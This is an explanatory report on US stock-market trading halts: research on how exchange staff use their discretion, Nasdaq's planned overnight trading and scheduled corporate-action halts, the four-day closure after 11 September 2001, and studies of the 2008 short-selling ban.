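This is evidence against the claim that halts calm trading, but the matching cannot remove every difference. Two announcements can move a price by the same amount even though one is much harder to interpret, and staff may be more likely to halt trading for that one. Higher volume is also not necessarily harmful, since it may include trades that people wanted to make during the halt. The data come from the NYSE of the late 1980s, when people on a trading floor did much of the work that computers do now.

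*Nasdaq Trading Halts* (2002), by William Christie, Shane Corwin and Jeffrey Harris, compares two ways of reopening a stock after a halt. Some stocks reopened the same day after five minutes of quoting. The gap between their best buying and selling prices more than doubled after the halt, and volatility rose to more than nine times its normal level. Other stocks reopened the next morning after 90 minutes of quoting. Their gap did not change significantly, and their volatility rose much less.

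This comparison avoids the problem of comparing stocks with news to stocks without it, because every stock in it had been halted. However, the stocks that reopened the next day also had a whole night for the news to spread, so the longer quoting period may not explain all of the difference. Nasdaq still uses five minutes for an ordinary news halt, but it now ends these halts with a single-price auction, which it did not have at the time of the study. The results support giving traders more time to exchange information before a restart, but they don't show whether five minutes is too short under the current system.

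### How staff use their discretion

Marshall and colleagues studied what leads an exchange to halt a stock, but did not examine whether the halt helps. In trading records from 2012 to 2015, they found 7,914 halts in the shares of 2,391 companies on the NYSE and Nasdaq. This count excludes funds, exchange-wide shutdowns and repeat halts on the same day. At least one halt occurred on 98% of trading days, and at least five occurred on 72%. The median halt lasted just under seven minutes, but the mean was about 100 minutes because a few halts were extremely long.

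These totals include automatic pauses triggered by price limits as well as discretionary halts. The records did not give the reason for Nasdaq halts, so the researchers called a halt "proactive" if the price had moved less than 5% in the previous five minutes and "reactive" if it had moved 5% or more. Proactive halts are more likely to reflect a person's judgement, and 92% of the classifiable NYSE halts with a news code were proactive. Some discretionary halts probably ended up in the reactive group, which blurs the comparison.

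Staff often halted trading before the price moved. When the news was bad, only about 1% of the average price change came before a proactive halt, compared with 78% before a reactive one. For good news, the figures were 15% and almost 85%. These percentages are shares of the price change from ten minutes before the halt to ten minutes after it.

To find out which stocks exchanges halt, the researchers compared quarters in which a company had a halt with quarters in which it did not, using 66,460 company-quarters. They also compared 168,187 of the filings (8-Ks) in which companies report major events to the SEC. Both times they adjusted for company size, trading volume, past volatility, the size of the news and other factors. Selection is less of a problem here because the study set out to explain how exchanges select stocks to halt.

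Bad news was more likely to lead to a halt than good news of the same size, measured by the stock's largest one-day move in the quarter. When a gain grew from 4.6% to 11.6%, the chance of a halt during the quarter rose by 1.9 percentage points. When a loss grew by the same amount, the chance rose by 2.7 points. The pattern was the same in the 8-K filings and on each exchange separately.

The difference was larger for proactive halts, where staff had more discretion. The same increase in the size of the news raised the chance of a proactive halt by 0.46 percentage points more when the news was bad, compared with 0.12 points for a reactive halt. Reactive halts are less common, but the difference was also smaller relative to their normal rate, at 5% compared with 14% for proactive halts. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

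Neither exchange's rules tell staff to treat bad news differently, and under FINRA's guidance a halt is more likely the more an announcement might move the price in either direction. There may still be good reasons for the difference, since margin calls can deepen a fall in price and people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains. But if exchanges want staff to act sooner on bad news, they could say so in the rules, where investors and regulators could debate it.

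The study does not prove that staff are biased. It measures the importance of the news by the price change, but staff often have to decide before they can see that change. Companies with bad news might also be quicker to ask for a halt, which would produce the same pattern.

The NYSE halted stocks less often than Nasdaq. NYSE companies had a halt in 2.8% of quarters, compared with 7.8% for Nasdaq companies. After adjusting for differences between the companies and their news, the figures were 2.9% and 4.9%. The researchers suggest that the NYSE needs fewer halts because its designated market makers must use their own money to trade when buyers and sellers are out of balance. The results fit that explanation but do not separate the market makers' effect from other differences between the exchanges.

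### Halts in a market that hardly closes

The overnight sessions planned for December 2026 are mainly for overseas investors, according to ABC News. They will also remove most of the time when companies can publish news while exchanges are closed. Nasdaq's daily break will shrink from eight hours to one, between 8 p.m. and 9 p.m.

According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment Nos. 2 and 3* (2026), Nasdaq told the SEC that staff would be on duty all night to watch trading and order halts. But the ten-minute notice requirement covers only news released between 7 a.m. and 8 p.m. For news released outside those hours, a company has until 6:50 a.m. to notify Nasdaq's MarketWatch. A company could therefore publish news at 2 a.m. and notify MarketWatch at 6:45, after investors had been trading on it for almost five hours. Staff might see the news on a newswire and halt the stock before then.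 If they don't, investors have only a general warning from their brokers that news can have an exaggerated effect at night.

Nasdaq has a firmer plan for corporate actions, which are changes a company makes to its own shares. In a one-for-ten reverse split, for example, an investor with 1,000 shares ends up with 100, each worth about ten times as much. If the broker's computer still holds an order to sell 1,000 shares, the broker could sell 900 shares the investor does not own. Exchanges and brokers used to update their systems overnight while the market was closed, and one hour is not enough time to do this.

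Nasdaq therefore proposed scheduled halts in June 2026. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2026), the rule took effect on filing but would not apply until overnight trading began. Nasdaq must start the halt between 8 p.m. and 9 p.m. on the evening before the change and reopen the stock with an auction at 8 a.m. If a reverse split takes effect on a Wednesday, the halt begins on Tuesday evening and investors lose 11 hours of trading. Nasdaq chose 8 a.m. so that staff could find errors before thousands of other stocks have their opening auctions at 9:30.

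The halt is mandatory for eight kinds of change:

- a new ticker symbol
- a new CUSIP, the number that identifies a security
- a dividend worth at least 25% of the share price
- a stock split or reverse split
- a merger that takes a private company public through a listed shell company
- a spin-off, in which shareholders receive shares in a separated business
- a change in the type of security
- a merger or other transaction that forces shareholders to exchange their shares

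A timetable works here because the exchange knows about the event in advance. A company planning a reverse split, for instance, must notify Nasdaq at least ten calendar days ahead, according to Dunshee's (2026) guide for listed companies. Staff do not have to guess how investors will react, and software can start the halt. Nasdaq already had a mandatory halt for reverse splits, which the SEC approved in 2023, and it expects other listing exchanges to adopt almost identical rules. NYSE American has adopted a similar rule even though it does not plan to trade overnight, because its halts also bind the exchanges that do.

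A ninth category covers any other corporate event for which Nasdaq decides that a halt is necessary or appropriate. Nasdaq calls this halt mandatory too, because it must halt the stock once it decides this. The decision itself is discretionary, since senior trading and regulatory officials judge each case on "the totality of the circumstances". But they decide before the event takes effect, so they have more time to question the company and warn traders than staff who learn of a takeover ten minutes before the announcement.

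## Closing the whole market and reopening it in September 2001

On the morning of Tuesday 11 September 2001, hijackers flew two airliners into the World Trade Center, a few blocks from the New York Stock Exchange. US stock and options exchanges did not open that day and stayed closed until Monday 17 September, missing four trading days. The exchanges decided to close themselves, without an order from the SEC. The SEC used its emergency powers on Friday 14 September to make reopening easier.

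The closure was the longest since the 1930s, as *Potential Terrorist Attacks* (2003) by GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, says. The House Committee on Financial Services' *Emergency Securities Response Act of 2001* (2001) incorrectly calls it the longest since the First World War. The NYSE did close for nearly four months in 1914, but it also closed in March 1933, when President Franklin Roosevelt suspended all banking in the Bank Holiday. The Bank Holiday began on Monday 6 March, and the economist William Silber's *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (2009) dates the first day of trading afterwards to 15 March, so the exchange missed at least seven weekdays.

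### Tuesday: the exchanges decide not to open

The first plane struck at 8:46 a.m., 44 minutes before the stock exchanges were due to open. The exchanges and the largest securities firms decided not to start trading. *Statement by SEC Chairman Harvey L. Pitt* (2001), issued the same day, called the decision a safety precaution that the SEC strongly supported and promised that trading would resume as soon as practicable.

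Some futures exchanges had already started trading. The New York Board of Trade, inside the World Trade Center complex, stopped trading and evacuated its staff, and the New York Mercantile Exchange, a few blocks away, did the same shortly after 9 a.m. According to the CFTC's *Report of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission on the Futures Industry Response* (2002), the Board of Trade cancelled the cocoa trades from the 15 minutes before it stopped, while the Mercantile Exchange let its morning trades stand and cleared them later. The CFTC checked that every futures exchange had closed, in case someone was planning an economic attack as well.

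The markets coordinated by telephone. Before noon, Nasdaq hosted a password-protected call for the stock, options and futures markets and their regulators. At 1 p.m. the President's Working Group on Financial Markets held its first call. Its members, the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, later that day endorsed the exchanges' plans to stay closed on Wednesday. Chicago's exchanges were undamaged, but they also closed on Wednesday in recognition of the attacks.

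The SEC could have suspended all trading under Section 12(k), provided the President did not object, but an order would have added little because every exchange had already stopped. Pitt gave a broader reason in his Senate testimony of 20 September, *The Condition of the U.S. Financial Markets Following the Recent Terrorist Attacks* (2001). The SEC saw its job as making sure the markets acted together, so it "listened first and responded only when the industry reached consensus". This approach relied on no exchange wanting to open alone. If one had, the SEC would have needed to persuade it to stay closed or issue an order.

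### Wednesday and Thursday: what had to be ready

On Wednesday Pitt and several colleagues took a train to New York to meet the heads of the exchanges, securities firms, banks and clearing houses. City and state officials came too, as did representatives of the electricity company Con Edison and the telephone company Verizon. The group agreed that the markets should reopen as soon as possible, but not if this would interfere with the rescue or put staff in danger. They ruled out reopening the stock markets on Thursday, left Friday possible, and set Monday as the latest date.

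Richard Grasso, the NYSE's chairman, told reporters that the decision would depend on whether the whole industry was ready, not on any one firm, according to Investment Executive's *U.S. equity markets committed to reopen by Monday* (2001). The table lists the group's main conditions and the problems it faced. The details come from GAO, the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE, Nasdaq Stay Closed*, and the SEC Historical Society's *Crisis and Resolve* (2005), which records what people who took part in the decisions said at a meeting four years later.

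| Condition | The problem that week |
|---|---|
| Rescue work could continue | Crews were still searching the rubble for survivors |
| Staff could get to work safely | Police restricted access to the area until Thursday, and no subway station within half a mile of the NYSE was open |
| Reliable power | Five of the seven power lines into lower Manhattan had failed |
| Working telephone lines | About 80% of the NYSE's communications network ran through a Verizon building that the attacks had put out of action |
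| Connections between firms and markets | By Friday, firms that normally handled only about 60% of orders could trade |
| A successful systems test | The industry could not run one until Saturday |

The first two conditions mattered most to the people involved. The attacks in New York killed almost 2,800 people, about three-quarters of whom worked in financial services. Reopening would have brought tens of thousands of workers back to streets that rescue crews needed. Grasso said on Thursday that finding survivors would take precedence over resuming trading.

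The NYSE's own systems were working, but the exchange could not run a useful market on its own. Edward Kwalwasser, then its head of regulation, recalled in 2005 that being open would have made no difference "if nobody came to the party". Seven of the ten largest securities firms had major operations in or across from the World Trade Center. Opening without some of them would also have been unfair to their customers. A pension fund usually has accounts with several brokers, so it could have sold its shares through another firm, but someone with a single broker might have had to wait to sell while the price fell.

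On Thursday morning Pitt visited the NYSE and met with Verizon and Con Edison without the securities firms, because he wanted a frank account of the damage. Some firms thought they could trade immediately, but others knew they could not. Emergency officials warned him that thousands of returning workers would disrupt the rescue. That afternoon the wider group agreed unanimously to wait until Monday to reopen. Pitt later said he had been fairly sure by that morning that they would need to wait until Monday, but thought it better to decide one day at a time.

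Pitt also said in 2005 that the SEC had publicly taken responsibility for the delay, to shield the exchanges from pressure to reopen. Some White House staff then circulated emails saying they hoped the SEC would let the markets open soon. But news reports at the time described a joint decision, and Pitt told the Senate within a week that the private sector had decided in consultation with the SEC. Sharing responsibility helped the group agree, but it left outsiders with no order to challenge and no single official who had to justify the closure.

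### Bonds and most futures return first

The Chicago futures exchanges reopened on Thursday. They first needed to know whether member firms with offices or banks near the World Trade Center could still send money and data to the clearing houses. Futures on US stock indexes stayed closed because the stocks were not trading.

Trading in government bonds also resumed on Thursday. Dealers trade these bonds with one another, often through specialist brokers, so they did not need a stock exchange to open, and some could work from elsewhere. The investment bank Lehman Brothers moved much of its trading to London. Resuming bond trading was also more urgent than resuming stock trading, because securities firms borrow against government bonds every day to fund their operations. Firms had already arranged more than $500 billion of this borrowing on Tuesday morning, and the attacks destroyed many of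 the records of these loans.

Pitt told the Senate that the Thursday reopening had brought no major problems, but GAO reported that many bond trades failed to settle because the money or the bonds did not arrive. The value of these failed trades rose from about $500 million a day to more than $450 billion on Wednesday, then averaged about $100 billion a day until 28 September. The peak came before the reopening, so the restart did not cause it. But the Bank of New York, one of the two main banks that settled these trades, did not regain its connection to the bond clearing house until Friday, a day after trading resumed. Kwalwasser recalled that the organisers also forgot to tell firms when the new trades should settle, so some assumed one day and others three or five.

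The Federal Reserve kept these failures from spreading by providing about $323 billion to banks between Tuesday and Friday. Without this money, firms still waiting for payments might have been unable to pay others. Bond trading could restart early partly because the central bank could cover the shortfalls while engineers repaired the connections.

The New York Mercantile Exchange, which handles much of the world's oil futures trading, reopened on Friday. Its building had survived, but damaged telephone circuits forced it to switch to an internet version of its trading system that it had never used. Staff tested the system that morning and opened it at 2:30 p.m. It went down eight minutes later because of a fault in users' trading rights, and came back at 4 p.m. The stock exchanges feared this kind of failure on a much larger scale. Several officials told GAO that opening and then having to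 close again would have badly damaged investors' confidence.

### The emergency orders of 14 September

On Friday the SEC used its emergency power under Section 12(k) for the first time. Congress had not yet widened the legal definition of an emergency, so damage to buildings and telephone lines did not qualify on its own. The SEC (2001) therefore based its order on the effects of the closure. It found that uncertainty about those effects threatened sudden and excessive price swings, and that sell orders might far outnumber buy orders when trading resumed.

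The SEC's main response was to make it easier for companies to buy back their own shares. Buybacks can push up the share price, so a company that makes them risks being accused of manipulation. Rule 10b-18 protects the company if it stays within certain limits, which normally rule out making the first trade of the day or buying in the last half hour. The company also could not buy more than about 25% of the stock's average daily volume, according to Annette Nazareth, who ran the SEC's market regulation division at the time.

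The SEC lifted the limits on timing and raised the limit on volume to 100% of normal daily trading. A company whose stock normally traded a million shares a day could now buy back a million instead of about 250,000, and could start at the opening, when panic selling seemed most likely. The rule's other conditions and the laws against fraud still applied.

Several other changes also encouraged buying or relieved pressure on firms:

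- Directors and other insiders who had sold shares in the previous six months could buy again without having to hand any profit to the company.
- Brokers could leave out the four closed days when calculating certain financial charges for trades that had failed to settle.
- Mutual funds could borrow from related companies and hold board meetings by telephone.
- Accounting firms could help clients near the World Trade Center recover their records without breaking the rules on auditors' independence.

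None of these measures stopped anyone from trading. The SEC refused requests to ban all short selling, make prices move in steps of ten cents, and allow more time to settle trades in stocks and corporate bonds. Pitt did not explain the refusals in his testimony, but in 2005 he included the short-selling ban among the "wild suggestions" the SEC had received. A ban would have removed some sellers, whereas the SEC was trying to bring in more buyers.

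The order covered the first five business days after the reopening. The SEC (2001) extended it to 28 September, the last day the law allowed, and then used Section 36 to keep the buyback relief in place until 12 October.

The House committee reported that most commentators thought the buyback relief had increased liquidity, making shares easier to sell. Some companies had announced large purchases. Cisco, for example, planned to buy up to $3 billion of its own stock, according to *SEC buy-backs eased to counter short-sellers*, an article published on the morning of the reopening. But the committee gave no figures on what companies bought, and the Federal Reserve cut interest rates the same morning. The relief may have helped without much affecting prices.

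### The Saturday test and the Monday opening

The exchanges had promised to reopen by Monday, but Grasso said on Thursday that they might reconsider if Saturday's test revealed serious faults. The test was necessary because many connections were new or hastily repaired. Officials at one exchange told GAO that lines that seemed to be working had kept failing unpredictably throughout the week.

The NYSE, Nasdaq, regional exchanges, brokers and clearing organisations took part, and the SEC sent staff to watch. They found only minor problems and fixed them. On Sunday the SEC confirmed in *Market Recovery Information* (2001) that all the stock markets would open the next day.

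The exchanges also had to find space for the American Stock Exchange (Amex), which could not use its damaged building. The NYSE gave Amex stock traders part of its trading floor, and the Philadelphia Stock Exchange took in Amex's options business. Over the same weekend, the NYSE and Nasdaq tentatively agreed to trade each other's stocks if either market failed.

Before trading began on Monday, the Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 3.5% to 3%, according to PBS NewsHour's *New York Stock Exchange Reopens to Sharp Losses* (2001). The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, still fell 684.81 points, or 7.1%. This was its largest one-day fall in points up to that time, but not among its ten largest in percentage terms, according to ABC News' *Dow Has Worst One-Day Point Drop Ever*. The S&P 500 fell 4.9%. A record 2.4 billion shares changed hands, and the systems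 handled the volume without serious trouble.

Pitt told the Senate that the delay had prevented panic selling by giving investors time to reflect. This is hard to check, since nobody knows how far prices would have fallen had the market opened on Wednesday. Analysts told PBS that the fall was milder than many people had feared, but that stocks had already been under pressure from weak profits and a slowing economy. The closure more clearly achieved its organisers' practical aim, which was a market that would stay open once it reopened. The market stayed open throughout its first day back, which was the busiest in the NYSE's history.

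### The cost of staying closed

For four days, shareholders who needed cash could not sell on a US exchange. They also could not protect themselves with US stock index futures, because those markets were closed too.

The closure was particularly awkward for option holders. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell a share at a set price until an expiry date. Part of its value comes from the time left for the share price to move in the holder's favour. Options expiring on Friday 21 September had nine trading days left on the morning of the attacks, but only five when the market reopened. Many traders wanted a later expiry date, but the Options Clearing Corporation, the clearing house for US options, said it had "no authority" to grant one.

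Option holders therefore lost four days of value, and the options' sellers gained. The SEC had allowed brokers to ignore those four days in some of their calculations, but no one had the power to do the same for option holders. Anyone writing rules for a long closure needs to decide in advance which deadlines to postpone.

### Why the reopening worked

Luck played a large part in how soon the stock markets reopened, because the main exchanges and clearing organisations escaped serious damage. GAO found that such damage would probably have kept the markets closed longer, because some of these organisations had no backup site.

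Earlier preparation also helped. The industry had spent years preparing for Y2K, the computer failures feared when the date changed to 1 January 2000. Few failures occurred, but the work left the SEC with contact details for firms' backup sites and staff who knew how to check firms' systems. The New York Board of Trade had built a backup trading floor in Queens after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. Although the 2001 attacks destroyed its main site, it resumed trading on Monday. Staff at the New York Mercantile Exchange could not reach its backup computers, which were one block from the World Trade Center.

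Many firms had also paid for two separate telephone connections as a precaution, but discovered that both ran through the same damaged Verizon building. They could not easily have known this beforehand. In some cases the connections were originally separate, but telephone companies later rerouted them without telling the customer.

The NYSE also gave Con Edison a list of the buildings its member firms used, so that those buildings could get power first. The SEC promised firms that if they came forward with problems, it would help solve them and would not blame anyone later, except for corrupt conduct. This gave firms less reason to hide problems that could have caused a failure on Monday.

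The regulators later set targets for recovering from another disaster. Nazareth said in 2005 that they expected the most important clearing organisations to recover within two hours and the largest firms within four. They also expected exchanges to be able to resume trading the next day. These targets gave officials a clearer idea of how soon a market should be able to reopen, but did not establish when it should close.

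### Hong Kong in 1987 and the United States in 2020

Hong Kong had also closed its stock market for four days, in October 1987, but for a different reason. On 19 October, during a worldwide crash, Hong Kong stocks fell about 11.1%, according to the securities regulator's *Establishment of the Securities and Futures Commission*. The next day the stock exchange closed for the rest of the week, saying it needed time to settle outstanding trades. The stock index futures market closed too. The Christian Science Monitor's *Brokers decry markets as a `bad joke'* reported that Hong Kong was the only major financial centre to do this.

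Many futures brokers could not pay what they owed. *Hong Kong stock market and exchange rate* (1989) describes how the government, banks and major brokers put together HK$2 billion to save the company that guaranteed futures contracts. When trading resumed on 26 October, the market fell 33% in a day, and the government and three banks had to arrange another HK$2 billion overnight. *Stock Exchange Closure* (1988), a confidential official assessment, concluded that the closure had damaged Hong Kong's image overseas.

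The closure may not have caused the 33% fall, since Hong Kong prices had to catch up with a week of turmoil elsewhere. It gave officials time to arrange the first rescue, but it could not remove the brokers' losses, and it kept traders from selling. In New York, engineers could repair the telephone lines and test the repairs, but Hong Kong's exchange had no comparable way to tell when its market would be safe to reopen.

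In March 2020, US officials kept the stock market open despite four automatic halts that month. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said on 17 March that the government wanted trading to continue, although it might shorten the hours. Staff safety was again a concern, because of Covid-19, but this time the NYSE could close its trading floor, as it did on 23 March, and continue trading electronically while many brokers worked from home. Power and communications were intact, so the conditions that had kept stocks closed in 2001 did not apply.

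## Banning one kind of trade in 2008

In September 2008 the SEC banned most short sales of financial companies' shares for 14 trading days and left every other kind of trade legal. The agency had refused to do this after the attacks of 2001. Because the market stayed open and kept producing prices, economists could measure the ban's effects in much more detail than those of a full closure.

### Why stop only one kind of trade?

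A restriction appeals to officials who think one kind of trade is causing most of the harm because, unlike a closure, it still lets owners sell and buyers buy.

Most financial economists consider short sellers useful, though they are easy to blame when prices fall. They profit by finding overpriced companies, and their selling moves prices closer to what those companies are worth. They also supply shares to people who want to buy. In the summer of 2007, US regulators repealed limits on short selling that dated from the Great Depression.

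Banks are a special case because they depend on lenders' confidence. An airline can still fly its planes after its share price halves, but a bank's lenders may become worried and withdraw their funding. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of long-term assets and $90 billion of debts, which leaves $10 billion of capital. After its share price drops, lenders refuse to renew $30 billion of loans. If the bank can sell assets quickly only at a 15% discount, it must sell about $35.3 billion worth to raise the cash, and the loss of about $5.3 billion wipes out more than half its capital. The low share price now looks justified, even if the bank was sound to begin with.

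Markus Brunnermeier and Martin Oehmke described a process like this in a 2014 model of "predatory" short selling. *The 2008 short-selling ban's impact on tail risk* (Bartl, Bostandzic and colleagues, 2024) cites it as one of two models in which a ban could make banks safer.

The same chain of events can begin with accurate news. If a bank is insolvent, short sellers may be the first to notice, and a ban suppresses a useful warning. A ban is also based on the assumption that short sales drive the price down, but frightened shareholders can sell just as fast.

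### The July order

The SEC started with a much narrower measure against "naked" short sales, in which the seller has not borrowed the shares first and may fail to deliver them to the buyer on time. On 15 July 2008 it ordered anyone shorting the shares of 19 financial firms to borrow them, or arrange to borrow them, beforehand. The firms included Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

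The SEC's main concern was false rumours. It pointed to Bear Stearns, an investment bank that had nearly collapsed in March after rumours that it was short of cash. As the share price fell, lenders stopped funding the bank on normal terms, and the Federal Reserve had to step in. The SEC argued that naked short selling could make such a panic worse, but its order gave no figures on how much naked short selling was happening. The order's only example of a short seller spreading a false rumour involved a company that was not on the list.

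The order gave traders six days to prepare. In that time, the SEC (2008) found that the order needed an exception for market makers, firms that continually offer to buy and sell a security. A market maker often sells a share to a customer before finding one to deliver, so a strict borrowing rule would have made its job harder.

On 29 July the SEC extended the order to 12 August, after consulting the Treasury and the Federal Reserve. It also promised to start work on a lasting rule, with public notice and comment. Adam Kolasinski, Adam Reed and Jacob Thornock later found that the order made the 19 firms' shares more expensive to borrow and reduced short selling in them. The order did not save Lehman Brothers, which filed for bankruptcy on 15 September, a month after it expired.

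### The September ban

The much broader ban followed within days. The table draws on the SEC's orders and on the history in *Shackling Short Sellers* (2013), by Boehmer, Jones and Zhang.

| Date in 2008 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 17 September | The SEC restricts naked short selling in all US stocks from the next day |
| Thursday 18 September | The UK regulator bans short sales of 32 financial stocks; after US markets close, the SEC issues its own ban |
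| Friday 19 September | The US ban takes effect |
| Sunday 21 September | The SEC amends the ban and lets exchanges choose which stocks it covers |
| Thursday 2 October | The SEC extends the ban on its last day |
| Friday 3 October | President George W. Bush signs the bank rescue law |
| Wednesday 8 October | The ban ends at 11:59 p.m. |

In its September order, the SEC said its concern had spread beyond the 19 firms. It said sudden price falls could raise doubts about a company's finances and create a crisis of confidence "without a fundamental underlying basis", which could then threaten the company's survival. The order stated only that short selling "may be causing" excessive price swings, and Section 12(k) did not require more.

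The SEC (2008) described the ban as a "time-out" for aggressive short selling. It acknowledged that short sellers normally make prices more accurate and trading easier. Its chairman, Christopher Cox, promised that the ban would "restore equilibrium to markets" and said it "would not be necessary in a well-functioning market".

#### Who could still sell short

In September 1931, after Britain announced that it was leaving the gold standard, the NYSE banned all short sales, including those by market makers. Buyers realised that few people could sell to them, and they drove prices up. The SEC's 2008 order therefore let registered market makers keep selling short as part of their normal work.

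A put option gives its buyer the right to sell a share at a set price. The firm that sells the option loses money if the share falls, and usually protects itself by shorting the share, so options needed separate treatment. The ban began on a day when many options and futures expired together, so the SEC gave options market makers an extra 24 hours before the ban applied to them. On Sunday the SEC exempted them for the rest of the ban.

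The exemption let a hedge fund get around the ban by buying put options from a market maker, which would then short the shares on its own account. The SEC (2008) tried to close this gap by forbidding market makers to sell short for new positions if they knew that a customer was increasing a bet against the company. Boehmer and colleagues point out that this gave market makers a good reason not to ask whether a customer was doing so. The SEC also had little authority over swaps, private contracts that can produce the same profit as a short sale.

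#### How the list grew

The SEC's announcement referred to 799 companies, but the order listed 797 stocks and left out many clearly financial companies. On Sunday the SEC gave the exchanges the job of choosing which stocks the ban covered. They could add banks, savings associations, brokers, investment advisers and insurers, along with any company that owned one.

The last category was very broad, because many manufacturers own a business that lends to their customers. General Motors, General Electric and IBM all joined the list. The NYSE added 32 stocks on Monday, 44 on Tuesday and 29 more by the end of the week. At some point, 931 stocks appeared on the SEC's and exchanges' lists.

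A company could also ask to leave, and eight did. They included a few brokers and asset managers, which may have worried about looking hypocritical because they earned money from other people's short sales.

#### How the ban ended

The ban was due to expire on 2 October. To extend it, the SEC had to find that the emergency still existed. Its one-paragraph explanation gave no evidence about whether the first ten days of the ban had helped. The extended ban would end three business days after the President signed the rescue law, or on 17 October if that came sooner. 17 October was the last trading day the SEC's emergency powers allowed.

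The SEC thus meant the ban to last only until a more direct remedy was in place. Once the law passed, traders knew when the ban would end, and the SEC did not have to judge whether markets were calm enough to lift it. Markets were not yet calm, and prices kept swinging violently after the ban ended.

### How researchers tested the ban

Boehmer and colleagues paired each of 727 banned stocks with a similar stock that was never banned. The whole market was in turmoil, so comparing the banned stocks before and during the ban would not have revealed much. Both stocks in a pair had to trade on the same exchange, and either both had options or neither did. From the stocks that met these conditions, the researchers chose the one closest in market value and dollar trading volume.

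They measured closeness by adding the two percentage differences. Suppose a banned company is worth $1 billion and $20 million of its shares trade each day. One candidate is worth $1.05 billion and trades $21 million a day, so it differs by 5% on each measure and scores 10. Another is worth $990 million and trades $26 million, so it differs by 1% and 30% and scores 31. The researchers would choose the first candidate because its score is lower.

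They then compared how much each stock in a pair had changed. One important measure was the effective spread, which is roughly what it costs to buy a share and immediately sell it again, as a percentage of its price. Among the largest quarter of companies, the average was:

| | Outside the ban | During the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned stocks | 0.29% | 0.76% | +0.47 points |
| Matched stocks | 0.23% | 0.30% | +0.07 points |

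The crisis made both groups more expensive to trade. If trading costs for the banned stocks would otherwise have risen as much as they did for their matches, the ban accounts for the remaining 0.40 points. The researchers' full calculation, which adjusts for differences in size, volume, volatility and share price, gives 0.35 points. An investor who bought and then sold $10,000 of one of these stocks would have paid about $35 more because of the ban.

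This method depends on the paired stocks being alike in every way that matters. Most banned stocks were financial and most of their matches were not, so bad news about banks could look like an effect of the ban. The researchers tried several ways around this problem, including studying what happened when the ban ended.

### What happened to trading

The ban stopped most short selling in large companies. Short sales fell from 28.2% of trading to 6.6%, a drop of about 77%. Market makers probably made most of the remaining short sales. The next table shows how much of the change in each size group the researchers attributed to the ban.

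| Companies by size | Median market value | Fall in short sales' share of trading | Increase in effective spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | $47 million | 3.0 points | No clear change |
| Second quarter | $139 million | 3.4 points | 0.65 points |
| Third quarter | $481 million | 13.6 points | 0.57 points |
| Largest quarter | $4.9 billion | 19.9 points | 0.35 points |

Trading conditions became much worse for all but the smallest companies, and individual trades moved prices further. Share prices of the larger companies also swung more within each day, but the researchers did not treat this as firm evidence because news about banks could have caused the swings.

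Before the ban, economic theory had not settled whether spreads would widen or narrow. Short sellers tend to be well informed, and a market maker loses money when it trades with someone who knows more. Under a 1987 model by Douglas Diamond and Robert Verrecchia, a ban would therefore let market makers offer better prices. Boehmer and colleagues found that spreads widened instead, and argue that many short sellers were doing a market maker's job. Computerised trading firms constantly offered to buy and sell large companies' shares, but many had not registered as market makers, so the exemption did not cover them.

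The SEC had only partly avoided the mistake of 1931, because its exemption depended on a firm's legal status rather than what it did in the market. The explanation fits larger companies well, since computerised firms concentrated on them, but it fits the second-smallest group less well, because spreads widened a lot there even though short selling fell only slightly.

The end of the ban provides a cleaner test, since no major new rescue policy began then. In the first week after it ended, short selling's share of trading in the largest companies rose by about 12 percentage points, and their effective spreads narrowed by 0.17 points. By the third week, spreads were 0.30 points narrower than in the last week of the ban. Prices were still volatile, which normally widens spreads.

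The damage was smaller in some comparisons that matter for policy. For eight of the systemically important firms from the July list, including Citigroup and Morgan Stanley, the effective spread rose by only 0.06 points. When the researchers compared only companies in the same industry, the increase was 0.10 points and barely significant. That sample had only 62 pairs, mostly industrial companies with modest finance businesses, so it is weak evidence about banks.

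Alessandro Beber and Marco Pagano (2013) studied bans in 30 countries. They also found wider spreads and some evidence that prices responded more slowly to news, but they found that the bans had no effect on share prices. Unlike Boehmer and colleagues, they found that small companies' shares suffered most. The disagreement may come from the mix of countries. Japan and South Korea, which had long bans on all stocks, accounted for 62% of the ban days in the sample, compared with 1% for the United States. Beber and Pagano could compare many kinds of ban, but they had no data on how much short selling each ban stopped.

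### Did the ban hold up prices?

Banned stocks rose 6.7% on the first day of the ban, while the stocks matched to them rose 3.5%. On the same day, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson announced what became the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), a $700 billion plan to buy bad assets from financial companies. The plan gave investors good reason to pay more for bank shares even without the ban.

If the ban had raised prices only by keeping pessimists out of the market, prices should have dropped when the pessimists returned on 9 October, but prices did not drop. By the end of 2008, banned stocks had done about 30% better than the stocks they were matched with. Boehmer and colleagues attribute this to government support, and calculate that a 30% gain was worth about $1.1 trillion to shareholders. That is more than TARP's headline size, but investors may also have expected further guarantees.

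The researchers also looked at 62 companies that joined the list later, many of them industrial companies with less to gain from a bank rescue. These stocks got no boost and did worse than their matches throughout the ban. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because a company that asked for protection from short sellers may have alarmed investors by asking, which could have hidden a small benefit from the ban.

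Harris, Namvar and Phillips (2013), by contrast, estimated that the ban inflated prices and transferred about $4.9 billion from buyers to sellers. If a ban lifts a share's price from $20 to $22, an investor whom the ban has given the confidence to buy pays the seller an extra $2 and loses that amount when the price returns to normal.

The size of this transfer depends on how much of the price rise came from the ban and how much from the rescue. If the rescue caused most of it, buyers received some real value for the higher prices they paid, and the transfer was much smaller. The lasting gap in prices and the weak performance of the later additions make a large effect from the ban hard to accept. Whichever estimate is right, there is little sign that the ban gave prices lasting support.

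### Did it make financial companies less likely to crash?

The SEC wanted to stop sudden collapses that could bring down a bank, not to lower trading costs. For a more direct test of whether the ban achieved this, Bartl and colleagues estimated each stock's marginal expected shortfall, its average loss on the market's worst 5% of days.

The researchers compared banned stocks with other financial stocks of similar size, debt and valuation. Expected losses rose by as much as 0.65 percentage points, about 17% above their average before the ban. The increase came from the largest companies and those that were already most exposed to a market fall. Smaller companies and companies whose shares had no options became somewhat safer.

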